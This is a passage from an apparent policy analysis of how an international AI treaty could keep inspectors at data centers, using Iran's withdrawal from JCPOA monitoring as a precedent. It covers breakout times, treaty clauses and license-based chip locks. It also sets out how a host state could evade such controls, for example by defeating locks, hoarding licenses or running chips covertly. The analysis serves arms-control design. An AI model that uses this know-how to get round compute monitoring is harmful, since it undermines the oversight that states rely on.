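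Brundage's most worrying point is that an AI breakout could conceivably take hours, minutes or even seconds, whereas Iran's would have taken about a year under the JCPOA. Brundage makes this claim tentatively, and says the most dangerous activities might instead take months. The time depends on what counts as a breakout. The hypothetical cluster would take weeks to train a 10^26 FLOP model from scratch, but hours to cross a 10^24 FLOP limit. Switching off a safety feature, or putting a finished model to a forbidden use, could take no longer than typing a command. Only the slower breakouts leave time for diplomats to meet, so an agreement that relied on negotiation after inspectors had left could do little about the faster ones.

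Gan's model shows how the time available might shrink even for the longer kinds. In the model, a follower country starts six months behind the leader. If the follower breaks the pause on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, which remains paused. It progresses quickly at first by copying the leader's work, then slows as less remains to copy. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, doubling their computing capacity every six months, so a follower that breaks the pause after one year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that breaks it after two years needs 5.7.

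For the leader to stay ahead, it has to meet this condition:

time to detect the breach + time to restart < time the follower needs to catch up

Open withdrawal seems to help the leader, because expelling inspectors cuts the time to detect the breach to zero. A state that only wanted to cheat would do better to keep the inspectors in and hide the work. But a staged withdrawal can remove the benefit to the leader. If the leader treats the end of unannounced visits as a legal quarrel, and the sealed recordings as a bargaining position, it may not restart until the host takes the equipment down. Iran's staged withdrawal took almost sixteen months, longer than any of the catch-up times in Gan's example.

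The exact figures deserve little weight, because Gan took several of them from judgments in a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model also treats being overtaken, even briefly, as decisive, though in the same example a follower that breaks a 36-month pause on the first day overtakes the halted leader and still loses the race to the final milestone. The general point still seems sound, because it assumes only that states keep adding chips during a pause. If the hypothetical cluster's capacity doubled every six months for two years, it could do 10^26 FLOP in less than two days. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by one of that plan's co-authors, describes such added capacity as "dry tinder" that would speed up a race if the deal collapsed.

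Brundage also gives the best reason for optimism, which is that computing supply chains should be easier to monitor than nuclear ones. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the most advanced chips, and one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to produce them, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons. The comparison is a little loose because it sets suppliers against owners. But the contrast with Iran holds, since Iran could make carbon fiber rotors in its own workshop, while no country can yet make leading AI chips that way. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors should track chips rather than search for hidden buildings.

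Rodriguez and Cox, who support Plan A, report that about 99% of the computing relevant to AI sits in large data centers that states could declare. The plan aims to make each side confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips are in sites it can audit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5% still matters because, for a state with two million H100-class chips, it would be 30,000 chips, enough to do 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months. A member of the Plan A team estimates that a competent covert Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's computing. That would be roughly 100,000 of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI counted, the same number as in the scenario's cluster.

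Tracking chips also addresses a different problem from the one Iran posed, because it makes a secret data center harder to equip. In a revocation, everyone already knows where the data center is and how many chips it holds, but the host has stopped admitting inspectors. A good chip count helps other governments calculate the most the cluster could have done, but it cannot narrow the range of possibilities below that maximum. Estimates from two Plan A co-authors suggest that they see open failure as the greater danger. One estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within its first ten years. *Five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, by another co-author, puts the risk of a covert project overtaking the deal at about 20%.

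## Which treaty terms would make withdrawal costly?

A treaty clause can change what a host state gains or loses by sending inspectors away from a data center, though it cannot physically keep them there. Clauses can be compared by how they affect the condition for withdrawal, pG > qS + B. With the earlier illustrative values of p = 0.3, G = 100, q = 0.5 and S = 40, and no benefits at stake (B = 0), withdrawal brings an expected gain of 30 and an expected loss of 20. To keep the inspectors in, a clause would have to lower the gain or raise the loss by a total of more than 10.

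### Binding access

A binding duty to admit inspectors mainly raises q, the chance of punishment. When Iran ended JCPOA monitoring, it could say it was only stopping voluntary measures. A government that breaks a binding agreement gives others a clearer reason to punish it. But if q rises only from 0.5 to 0.6, the expected loss rises from 20 to 24, which is still less than what the government gains by withdrawing.

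Modified Code 3.1 shows that a legal obligation alone may not keep a state in compliance. The IAEA regards the code as legally binding. In June 2026 it reported that Iran was still not applying the code, and was the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement not to do so. Iran has announced plans for several new reactors without giving the IAEA their early designs. The IAEA has reminded Iran of its obligation many times, but breaking the code carries no automatic penalty.

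From 2021 until the bombing of June 2025, Iran mostly kept to the 1974 safeguards agreement, which it accepted as binding, but dropped nearly everything it called voluntary. It may simply have feared the consequences of a complete break, but a binding agreement is useful partly because it makes clear which step others will treat as a break. An AI agreement should therefore make access an obligation, and it should not repeat the JCPOA's mistake of recording one side's view that it may stop meeting its commitments "in whole or in part".

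### Notice before exit

A notice clause requires a state to announce its withdrawal in advance, and its obligations, including inspection, continue until the notice period ends. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, requires three months' notice to the other members and the Security Council, with a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have jeopardized the state's supreme interests. The Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires 90 days' notice in almost the same words.

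According to research reviewed in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), exit clauses make governments more willing to join, and a long wait before exit makes it harder for a member to leave suddenly and exploit the others. In the condition, notice lowers G, because the host loses the advantage of surprise, and raises q, because other governments have time to agree on a response.

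Notice periods vary a great deal. Most of the periods below come from Finke's survey of comparable treaties.

| Agreement | Notice | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | Statement of extraordinary events |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Statement of extraordinary events |
| New START | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| START (1991) | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | No exit while the state is in an armed conflict |
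| Paris Agreement on climate | 1 year | No notice in the first three years |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | One state's notice ended the treaty for all |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months | Extraordinary circumstances |
| Scher and colleagues' draft for AI | 12 months | Removal or disabling of chips |

North Korea found a way around the NPT's requirement of three months' notice before withdrawal. It gave notice in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that it owed no more notice because it had already served nearly all of the three months (*UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 2011). It had expelled the inspectors two weeks earlier, so no inspection could continue while other governments considered their response. Bunn and Rhinelander (2005), in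 *The Right to Withdraw from the NPT*, argue that the right to leave is not unconditional, but the NPT's members never issued a joint ruling on whether North Korea had left.

An AI treaty could close that loophole by stating that a suspended withdrawal notice is void and that the notice period runs only while inspectors have full access. But the treaty could not force a departing government to comply during the notice period. For example, when President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, he said the country would stop implementing it that day, although it could not formally leave until November 2020.

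Article XV of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require much more of a departing state than twelve months' notice. During that period, the state would have to remove its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment from its territory or permanently disable them, under the supervision of the other parties. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond any withdrawal clause they could readily find. The closest precedent is probably in American nuclear trade law, which requires cooperation agreements to let the United States demand its equipment back if the partner ends its IAEA safeguards agreement.

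The removal clause raises B because the host would lose its chips as well as its permission to train, but only if the host leaves lawfully. A government that wanted to race would have no reason to give notice and surrender its chips when it could expel the inspectors and keep the chips. It might also give notice, cooperate for a while and then stop. If the hypothetical host with 100,000 chips had handed over half of them by the sixth month, the other 50,000 could do 10^26 FLOP in 58 days. The schedule would therefore need to disable most of the chips in the first weeks.

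Finke proposes a four-month notice period in case a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center for them. A member that wants to stay ahead must be free to leave before the data center is finished. The fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale data center is twelve months, but one frontier data center was completed in about four. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analyzed 86 agreements, and Finke notes that four months is at the 28th percentile of their notice periods, so most of them require a longer wait. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether.

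Finke's period protects the state that leaves, while Scher and colleagues' protects the states that remain. For an exchange between the United States and China, which have most of the chips, the remaining states' interest seems more important. But whether inspection continues during the notice period matters more than whether the period lasts four months or twelve. Suppose that in Gan's race model the leader needs five months to restart and the follower needs 5.7 to catch up. Without notice, the leader has 0.7 months to spare. If the host gives four months' notice and allows inspection throughout, the leader has 4.7, provided the treaty lets it begin preparing on the day the notice arrives. If the host ignores the clause, the leader has only 0.7 months, even if the treaty requires twelve months' notice.

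A treaty can also impose some duties that continue after a state withdraws. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing foreign investments for twenty years after a member leaves. An AI treaty could similarly let inspectors keep checking every chip that a state acquired while it was a member. The investment rule is partly enforceable because investors can take a former member to arbitration and try to seize its assets abroad. Inspectors would need a comparable way to enforce their rights.

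### Permission that lapses when inspection stops

A lapse clause would raise B by making permission to train depend on inspection. Article VII of Scher and colleagues' draft contains a strict version. If the agreement's technical body decides that it cannot adequately verify what the chips are doing, even without proof that the host cheated, the operator must power them off, and inspectors or approved devices must confirm that they stay off.

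Scher and colleagues point to American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless federal inspectors are on site. A meat company that locked the inspectors out would have to stop work. The comparison is imperfect because the government can close a company's plant, but no one has that authority over a state.

Even so, the clause would make a violation much easier to see. Other governments would only need to know whether the chips were on, instead of having to guess what they were computing. Infrared satellite images can help to show whether the chips at a large site are on. The host could still run a few chips unnoticed. If it kept 5% of the hypothetical cluster on, those 5,000 chips would take 58 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, compared with three days for the whole cluster.

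Negotiators could also grant permission in short stages, each renewed only if inspectors certify that monitoring is working. This would let negotiators tighten the limit between stages as training methods improved. But permission should lapse as soon as inspection stops, not at the end of the stage. Otherwise, a host with a 30-day permit could expel the inspectors on the first day, and the hypothetical cluster could do 10^26 FLOP before the permit ran out.

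The treaty would need to allow for accidents, such as a broken network link. In 24 hours the cluster could do about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is roughly a third of a 10^25 limit, which might be tolerable, but more than three times a 10^24 limit.

If the rival government had to consent to renewing permission at each stage, it could refuse until the host made concessions on trade or territory. Renewal should therefore follow automatically from the inspectors' technical findings. The inspectors might still hesitate to report a failure, because shutting down a large data center would cut off its ordinary users, perhaps including hospitals and banks.

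If the host values the lapsed permission at 20, its expected loss in the example rises from 20 to 40, and it no longer gains by withdrawing. The lapse would work best against a host that wants to bargain and then return to lawful training. A host that has decided to train a forbidden model would not care about losing permission, but the treaty could still impose a loss on it by also releasing its rivals from their own limits. If that release were automatic, the rivals would be more likely to restart in time.

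It would also make an accidental race more likely, since a technical fault could end the pause for everyone. A short delay before the release would give governments time to repair the fault. But a ten-day delay would let the cluster do 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so negotiators would have to weigh the danger of that extra computation against the danger of an accidental race.

### Records held outside the host state

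Iran could bargain with its recordings because they never left the country. If the Agency had held readable copies in Vienna, Iran could not have offered to release past footage or threatened to delete it. Keeping copies abroad therefore lowers p, the chance that withdrawal wins a concession. If p falls from 0.3 to 0.15, the expected concession is worth only 15, and withdrawal is no longer worthwhile.

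Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body would have to pass everything it collected, including monitoring data and inspection results, unfiltered to both the United States and China. START is a precedent. Under that treaty, Washington and Moscow exchanged nearly all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights. Each also had to supply any equipment the other needed to play the data back.

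Data center records are more sensitive than most missile data, because a full recording of network traffic could contain the model itself. The host could encrypt the recordings before they went abroad, but if it alone held the key, it could regain its leverage by refusing to hand the key over. A technique called secret sharing could help by splitting the key among, for example, five custodians in different countries, so that opening the recordings requires any three of them. The host would then have to trust that no three custodians would conspire against it and that nobody would steal enough of the shares.

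Storing recordings abroad protects only those already sent. A host can still cut the connection and create a new gap in the record. For AI, that gap is the main danger because old recordings quickly lose their value, so copies abroad would help AI inspectors less than they would have helped the IAEA.

Governments could also put the chips themselves in foreign custody. Scher and colleagues mention moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. This would greatly raise B, but the third country would become the host and could use access as leverage against everyone. The United States and China also seem very unlikely to send their best chips abroad unless they are already deeply worried about AI.

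### Automatic penalties

A penalty that needs a fresh political decision may never come. Snapback was an attempt to solve this problem for Iran. The negotiators worried that if Iran broke the JCPOA, one of the Security Council's five permanent members would veto new sanctions, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. Resolution 2231 therefore reversed the usual vote:

1. A state participating in the JCPOA notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
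2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on a resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted.
3. Any permanent member can veto that resolution, and it also fails if it gets fewer than nine of the fifteen votes.
4. If the Council has adopted no such resolution after 30 days, the old sanctions apply again.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notification on 28 August 2025. They had offered to extend the deadline if Iran restored the Agency's access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. According to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025), they complained that Iran had not engaged with the offer. A draft to keep the sanctions lifted failed in mid-September, with 4 votes in favor, 9 against and 2 abstentions. A Chinese and Russian draft to delay snapback for six months failed on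 26 September by the same vote. Neither draft got the nine votes it needed, so no permanent member had to use a veto. The sanctions returned at the end of the 30 days.

Iran, China and Russia say the UN sanctions never returned. *UN Sanctions on Iran* (Sedehi, 2026) sets out their three arguments: the Europeans had not negotiated in good faith, they had not completed the JCPOA's dispute procedure, and they could not enforce a deal they had failed to honor. On this view, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, and the old sanctions ended with it. According to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), the Europeans answered that they had activated the dispute procedure in January 2020.

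Sedehi notes that the JCPOA's Joint Commission never met to consider that complaint, and that the Europeans had earlier raised the same procedural objection to Iran's own cuts in compliance. Still, the resolution's snapback paragraph requires only a notification and a 30-day wait, so the Europeans' reading of the text is better. *Snapback*, from the British defense institute RUSI, concludes that the Europeans were fully within their rights, but that the refusal of Russia and China will probably weaken the sanctions seriously.

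The negotiators had removed the veto over restoring sanctions but not over enforcing them. The committee that oversees these sanctions decides by consensus, and a single objection within ten days blocks a proposal. Sedehi explains that Russia and China can therefore stop the committee from adding companies to the sanctions list or investigating violations. They can also block the panel of experts that used to help it. In the example, suppose snapback raises q from 0.5 to 1, but some countries ignore the sanctions and this halves their effect, so S falls from 40 to 20. The expected loss is still 20, and withdrawal is still worthwhile.

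In practice, q was not close to 1 either. Snapback was automatic only after someone triggered it, and the Europeans waited more than six years after Iran first exceeded the JCPOA's limits to do so. They acted partly because the mechanism was about to expire. In an AI treaty, the inspectors' report that they had lost access could start the countdown, so that no government would need to make an accusation.

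Snapback did not bring the inspectors back. It may have helped produce the Cairo agreement, which Iran signed twelve days into the countdown, but that agreement set no deadlines, and Iran suspended it when the sanctions returned. Davenport (2025), in *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, reports that President Pezeshkian promised to stay in the NPT, although other officials had threatened to leave. The Europeans had used their strongest threat, and they could not lift the sanctions again without a new Council resolution. A series of smaller penalties, each ending automatically when access returns, would leave the host more reason to cooperate.

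Snapback also relied on old sanctions that could be restored. States joining an AI agreement would probably not have such sanctions against them, so they would have to write the penalties in advance, such as a halt to chip sales and maintenance. Each government could put these penalties into its own law, which would make them harder to block because they would not depend on an international committee. But a later legislature could repeal them, and suppliers would lose money whenever the penalties took effect.

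### The threat of force

Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft is meant to raise S, the harm a state suffers from punishment. It lets parties take "Protective Actions" against a state when there is credible evidence that the state is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centers. Except in emergencies, force is meant to be a last resort after measures such as sanctions. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. Article XII also applies to states outside the agreement, so a state can't escape these actions by withdrawing.

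Scher and colleagues argue that governments would consider force anyway, so it is better to state when they may use it and to set limits. That is a reasonable argument for writing the rules down, but the legal basis for using force is doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which allows self-defense if "an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would not accept that a training run is an armed attack or an imminent one. The threat of force is also least believable against the United States and China, the countries that matter most, because both have nuclear weapons.

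A more basic objection is that a host that fears attack has a reason to hide its data centers. Liechtenstein reports that Iran was still citing the threat of attack in November 2026. Iran's motives are mixed, but a government that did not want to bargain could sincerely make the same complaint.

This fear raises the left-hand side of the condition, the host's expected gain from withdrawing, because it makes secrecy more valuable. Suppose the treaty creates a 5% chance of a strike that would inflict a loss of 400 on the host. The expected loss from withdrawing rises from 20 to 40, which would be enough to keep the inspectors in if the expected gain stayed at 30. But if the threat also makes secrecy worth 20 more to the host, the expected gain rises to 50, and the host still comes out 10 ahead by withdrawing, as it did before.

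An attack can also destroy the means of confirming that it worked. Under Article XII, an attack must end when the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has stopped or verifies that the host has given up or destroyed its chips, though the attacker may also decide for itself that the threat is over. The Agency has not been able to account for Iran's enriched uranium since the bombing of June 2025. After a strike on a data center, inspectors might not know whether the host had already copied the model elsewhere.

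The draft could reduce this problem by having each party promise not to attack a site while inspectors have full access to it. Declaring a data center would then make it safer. But Iran's experience would make such a promise hard to believe, because inspectors were still visiting Fordow and Natanz in the week the bombing began.

### A remedy for a wronged host

All these terms are designed for cases where the host is at fault. Iran cut access only after the United States had left the JCPOA, and Iran had little remedy under the deal except to stop keeping its own commitments. Snapback was useless to Iran because it could only restore sanctions on Iran.

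The United States was the first government to try snapback, though it had already left the nuclear deal. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026) dates the attempt to August 2020. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), the United States argued that Resolution 2231 gave it a fixed right to start the process, and that leaving a non-binding political deal had not changed this. France, Germany and the United Kingdom replied that the attempt "would be incapable of legal effect", according to the Crisis Group, and Russia and China also contested it. An AI treaty should state that a party loses the right to trigger penalties while it is in serious breach. The general legal principle that a wrongdoer cannot enforce a bargain is a weak substitute because, as Sedehi notes, the International Court of Justice has treated it cautiously.

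Ordinary treaty law offers a better starting point. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, counts thirteen articles of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that govern exit when a treaty has no rules of its own. Under Article 60, a serious breach by one party can entitle another to suspend the treaty. But Article 72 requires the parties not to obstruct the treaty's resumption during the suspension, and deleting monitoring records would obstruct it. These rules did not clearly protect the camera recordings in Iran, because the JCPOA's parties had described their commitments as voluntary. An AI agreement could state the principle explicitly by allowing a wronged host to suspend benefits but not to stop the recording.

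Such a remedy might work as follows:

1. The host files a complaint. The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and answer within five days, the limits in Scher and colleagues' draft.
2. If the answer does not settle the matter, the host may bar the accused state's nationals from its data centers and stop that state from seeing the monitoring data. The recorders keep running, and encrypted copies keep going to custodians abroad.
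3. A neutral team examines the records for one purpose, to find out whether the host has crossed the training limit, and tells every party yes or no.
4. The accused state forfeits a deposit of money or chips in stages until it ends the breach or an independent panel rejects the complaint.
5. When the dispute ends, the accused state regains its access, including access to the stored records.

Under the February 2021 arrangement, the IAEA's cameras in Iran kept recording under seal, which was a partial version of this remedy. Foreign custody would have put the footage beyond Iran's reach and might have saved the missing recording from Karaj. It would not have provided footage for the six months when Karaj had no cameras. A duty to keep the equipment running would have done so if Iran had obeyed it.

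The deposit would be too small to cover a breach on the scale of the American exit. Iran's oil exports fell by about 1.75 million barrels a day, worth about $38 billion a year at an assumed $60 a barrel. Few governments would leave that much money with a foreign custodian, so the remedy suits smaller disputes, such as a delayed delivery of chips.

For a larger breach, the treaty could permit the host to exceed some of its own limits while inspectors watched. Iran did something similar between July 2019 and February 2021, when it exceeded the enrichment limits but left the inspectors' access largely intact. This is safer than a blackout, but a host could not convincingly give up a model it had trained in the meantime. The permitted excess would therefore have to stay below the level the parties considered dangerous, which limits the pressure it could exert.

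The yes-or-no reports are necessary because rivals could not wait months for sealed records, but they also give the accused state most of what it wants from inspection while it is still breaking its own promises. The host would therefore have less leverage than Iran had, and its parliament might object, as Iran's did in 2021, that the country was still providing inspection and getting nothing in return. The deposit and the relaxed limits would have to make up for the lost leverage.

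A host could also invent a grievance, but a false complaint would do fairly little harm because the recording and the neutral checks would continue while the panel considered it. The panel should not be made up of the parties to the dispute. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the Executive Council decides whether a party has broken the agreement, and its first members are the United States and China, so either might end up judging its own conduct.

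If the remedy worked, it would lower p, because a host that could get compensation while the recorders ran would gain less by switching them off. The host could still switch them off, because the machines would be in its buildings. But a legitimate grievance would no longer be a good excuse for doing so, and rival governments could treat the blackout as a reason to restart their own training without waiting to learn what the host wanted.

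## Could AI chips be made to stop when inspection stops?

A treaty can end permission to train when inspectors leave, but a host that has expelled them can ignore the clause and keep its chips running. Some researchers have therefore proposed chips that stop unless someone outside the host's control keeps approving their use. A host that expelled inspectors would get no further approvals, so it would lose the training that the agreement allowed even if no other government acted. That loss is part of B in the condition pG > qS + B. With the earlier values, the host no longer gains by withdrawing once B exceeds 10.

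### Expiring licenses

An expiring license is a digital permission that a chip's owner has to renew at set intervals. Without it, the chip stops or slows. This would work better than a command to switch off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner controls what information reaches a chip and could block the command. Blocking messages from a licensing authority would only make the license run out.

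Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Each chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks", circuits that each control something the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the routing of data. A block would work in five steps:

1. When the owner switches the chip on, the block's allowance is zero and it does nothing.
2. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the key-holders.
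3. If the key-holders approve, they use a secret digital key to sign a license that works only for that number, so the owner cannot use it twice.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block stops, and the chip's calculations fail.

The block can check signatures but not create them, so the chip holds no secret that would let a thief forge licenses. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would add about 0.5% to the transistor count of a chip like the H100, which has 80 billion. Several governments could share the signing key, so that a license would be valid only if enough of them had signed.

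*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a simpler version in firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip's basic functions. The license is a small file that specifies the chip and how many clock cycles it may run. When those cycles run out, the chip checks its memory for another valid license and halts if there is none. Storing several licenses would prevent needless interruptions, but it would also let a host run its chips for longer after the last approval.

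### How long should a license last?

Suppose the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, which can do 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, has a 14-day license, and the host expels the inspectors just after a renewal. Before the license runs out, the cluster can do about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is five times a limit of 10^25, but only half of a 10^26 run. Negotiators therefore have to choose the renewal period by deciding which run they want to prevent:

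longest safe license = (size of the run to prevent − work the host may already have saved) ÷ speed of all the chips it could link

The saved work matters because a host could lawfully train a model up to a limit of 10^25 FLOP, expel the inspectors and then continue. If the danger begins at 10^26 FLOP, the host needs another 9 × 10^25, which would take this cluster 26 days. A 14-day license would stop it in time. But if the host could link ten such clusters, it would need only 2.6 days and could finish before the license expired. The limit also has to be well below the size that worries negotiators, because a host could stop training just below the limit and cross it within minutes of expelling the inspectors, and no practical license is short enough to prevent that.

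With short licenses, a broken network link could shut down a lawful data center. Petrie suggests making licenses valid for days, to give operators time to restore contact by satellite or carry in new licenses on a storage device. Frequent renewal itself seems feasible, since one of Petrie's calculations assumes two licenses a day for each block. A 12-hour license would let this cluster perform about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP before it expired.

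A license can also cover an amount of work instead of a period of time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one that permits a set number of operations or memory transfers. This limits the computing directly, even if the chips turn out to be faster than the negotiators assumed. But idle chips would keep their allowances, and a host might save these up before expelling the inspectors. Key-holders could prevent that by also giving each license an expiry date.

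### What can a host do with locked chips?

The host still has the chips and can try to defeat the lock. Petrie's design is meant to make this slow, because an attacker would have to disable most of the thousands of blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits beside them, then do the same to thousands more chips. Petrie mainly considers an attack by a secret private project with about a billion dollars. A host that has expelled its inspectors is a government openly holding the chips, which Petrie treats as a more ambitious case.

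Petrie and colleagues would instead put the license check in a separate processor and seal it with the chip in a self-destructing enclosure of the kind proposed for verification hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, concede that nobody could at first trust such an enclosure to hold against someone with unrestricted access. They would have inspectors check a random sample of devices for tampering, but expelling the inspectors would end those checks too.

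It is therefore safer to treat a lock as a delay, and nobody can say how long a determined government would need to break it. A host that unlocked only 10,000 of its 100,000 chips would still be slowed, needing about 290 days instead of 29 for a training run of 10^26 operations. If infrared images showed a large site still running after its licenses had expired, other governments would also know that the host had broken the lock.

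The licensing system also has weak points outside the chip. Anyone who stole the signing keys could approve anything, and if someone destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would stop permanently. A flaw in the cryptography could let someone forge licenses. Petrie recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use no cryptography, so that one flaw would not unlock everything.

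### Mutual off-switches

Rival governments could also sign the licenses for each other's AI chips. In the simplest version that Aarne and Petrie describe, each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing to renew those licenses. American chips, for example, would need a Chinese signature.

Aarne and Petrie do not expect governments to use this power regularly. They think it would give a country that had fallen behind in AI some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology, and this is part of the purpose of their proposal.

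The chips would run until their current licenses ended. For a related scheme, in which a chip's rules expire unless the parties sign an update, Aarne and Petrie mention periods of one month and three months, which they chose to keep the rules current, not to deal with an expulsion of inspectors. The hypothetical cluster could do about 10^26 FLOP in one month and 3 × 10^26 in three, so either period would be too long to stop a host that had expelled inspectors.

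Each side would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips, because it would want those enclosures to be hard to open. They don't suggest this for the processor that checks the licenses, because a hidden flaw might let the rival bloc restrict the chips in unexpected ways. Instead, each device could contain two processors, one from each bloc, and lock if their outputs did not match.

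A more serious problem is that a lock also restrains the innocent party. If one state secretly learned to unlock its own chips, its rival's would stay locked, and the cheating state could make things worse by refusing to sign the rival's renewals. Aarne and Petrie analyze this with a simple model of two states. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, W is the value of winning an AI race, c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first state to break the agreement wins. Breaking it pays when

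W × (1 − c) × w > 1

They take W = 1.5 and c = 0.1 as reasonable values. If the other state can restart its own program at once, w is close to 0.5, the left side is about 0.68, and cheating is not worthwhile. If locked chips delay the other state enough to raise w to 0.8, the left side is 1.08 and cheating is worthwhile.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one in which the chips enforce the rules. They make an exception for a breakout too fast for anyone to respond to, perhaps within hours. In 2025 they did not think such a breakout very plausible, though Brundage, writing at about the same time, thought it conceivable. The case for locking chips depends heavily on how plausible it is.

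### Clusters in third countries

Putting the clusters in another country needs no new hardware, and the owner cannot expel inspectors from a building it does not control. Harack and colleagues treat location as a form of enforcement because a state that leaves an agreement might seize whatever is on its own territory. But with no license period, the chips run until the host government cuts the power, which might take an hour, or months if its ministers disagree.

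Companies already train models abroad on commercial terms. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to train their latest language models. In Japan, Tencent is renting 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips from a cloud company under a $1.2 billion contract. Even if those chips were no faster than the ones in the hypothetical cluster, they could do 10^25 FLOP in about 19 days. These arrangements show that a company can train large models in another country, but not that Beijing would put its most important clusters under another government's control.

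The owner would also have to worry about more than one government. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centers outside the United States, notes that the country where a data center stands often claims jurisdiction over it, while the operator's home country can act through the operator. An American company's data center in Malaysia could receive conflicting orders from the Malaysian and American governments. According to the same review, many countries already think that relying on data centers abroad undermines their sovereignty, and both India and the European Commission want more data centers at home.

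Seizing the chips would not recover a model that the owner had already copied home, so an agreement would have to control what left the data center. Military work raises a further difficulty, because few governments would let their armed forces depend on computers abroad. Harack and colleagues sketch an arrangement that might help, in which a state would develop models only in large data centers at known locations, while its military ran finished models in hidden data centers. If the state left the agreement, it would risk its development sites but not its ability to fight. The same division would let a state send only its training clusters abroad. Harack and colleagues say the arrangement assumes that only developing AI, and not running it, can substantially change the balance of power.

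| Design | Who can stop the chips | What the host or owner can do | How long the chips run after the last approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licenses | The states or international body that share the signing key | Keep the chips and try to defeat the lock | Until the current license and any stored ones run out |
| Mutual off-switches | The rival government | The same, and refuse the rival's renewals in return | Until the current license runs out |
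| Third-country siting | The country where the cluster stands, and perhaps the operator's home country | Use the chips remotely and copy results home | Until someone cuts the power |

### How ready is the technology?

Locks that could withstand tampering by a government are still mostly designs. Petrie's proposed security blocks use standard circuit components, but they are meant for the next generation of chips. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues thought that very strong physical security and its software could take several years to develop. Baker and colleagues found the same year that many technologies for overseeing chips did not yet exist or had never faced a serious attack.

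The 2026 pilots described earlier tested ways to monitor chips, but a working monitor does not prove that a lock would hold. *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, a newsletter article by Kellerman, reports that Nvidia has confirmed its AI chips can transmit their location, and that a start-up has programmed an H100 to exchange timed signals with Google data centers. Such a check could become a lock if the chip halted whenever it could not confirm its location, but it would then need protection against tampering.

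Locks on future chips would not affect the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch AI has counted. Petrie says firmware licenses are the fastest option for existing security hardware, but a sophisticated attacker might need to defeat only one part of the chip. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips and then a recall to refit some. Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may need replacing.

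Waiting for the old chips to become outdated would not be enough. If a state doubled its computing capacity every six months and bought only locked chips, the old ones would provide a sixteenth of the total after two years, but 100,000 of them could still do 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Inspectors would have to seal or watch them, so the agreement would still depend on access.

Chips that the host makes itself are even harder to control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says that manufacturers would probably include licensing only if a regulation or treaty required it. A government that controlled its own chip factories could ignore the treaty, leave out the licensing or keep all the licensing keys.

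Aarne and Petrie accept that no lock could bind such a state permanently, but they think the state would have to leave gradually because it would need time to produce enough unlocked chips. Other states could react in the meantime. Aarne and Petrie would post representatives of the main blocs inside factories to make sure the factories install the locks. A host could expel these representatives as easily as inspectors at a data center.

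### Leverage in the key-holders' hands

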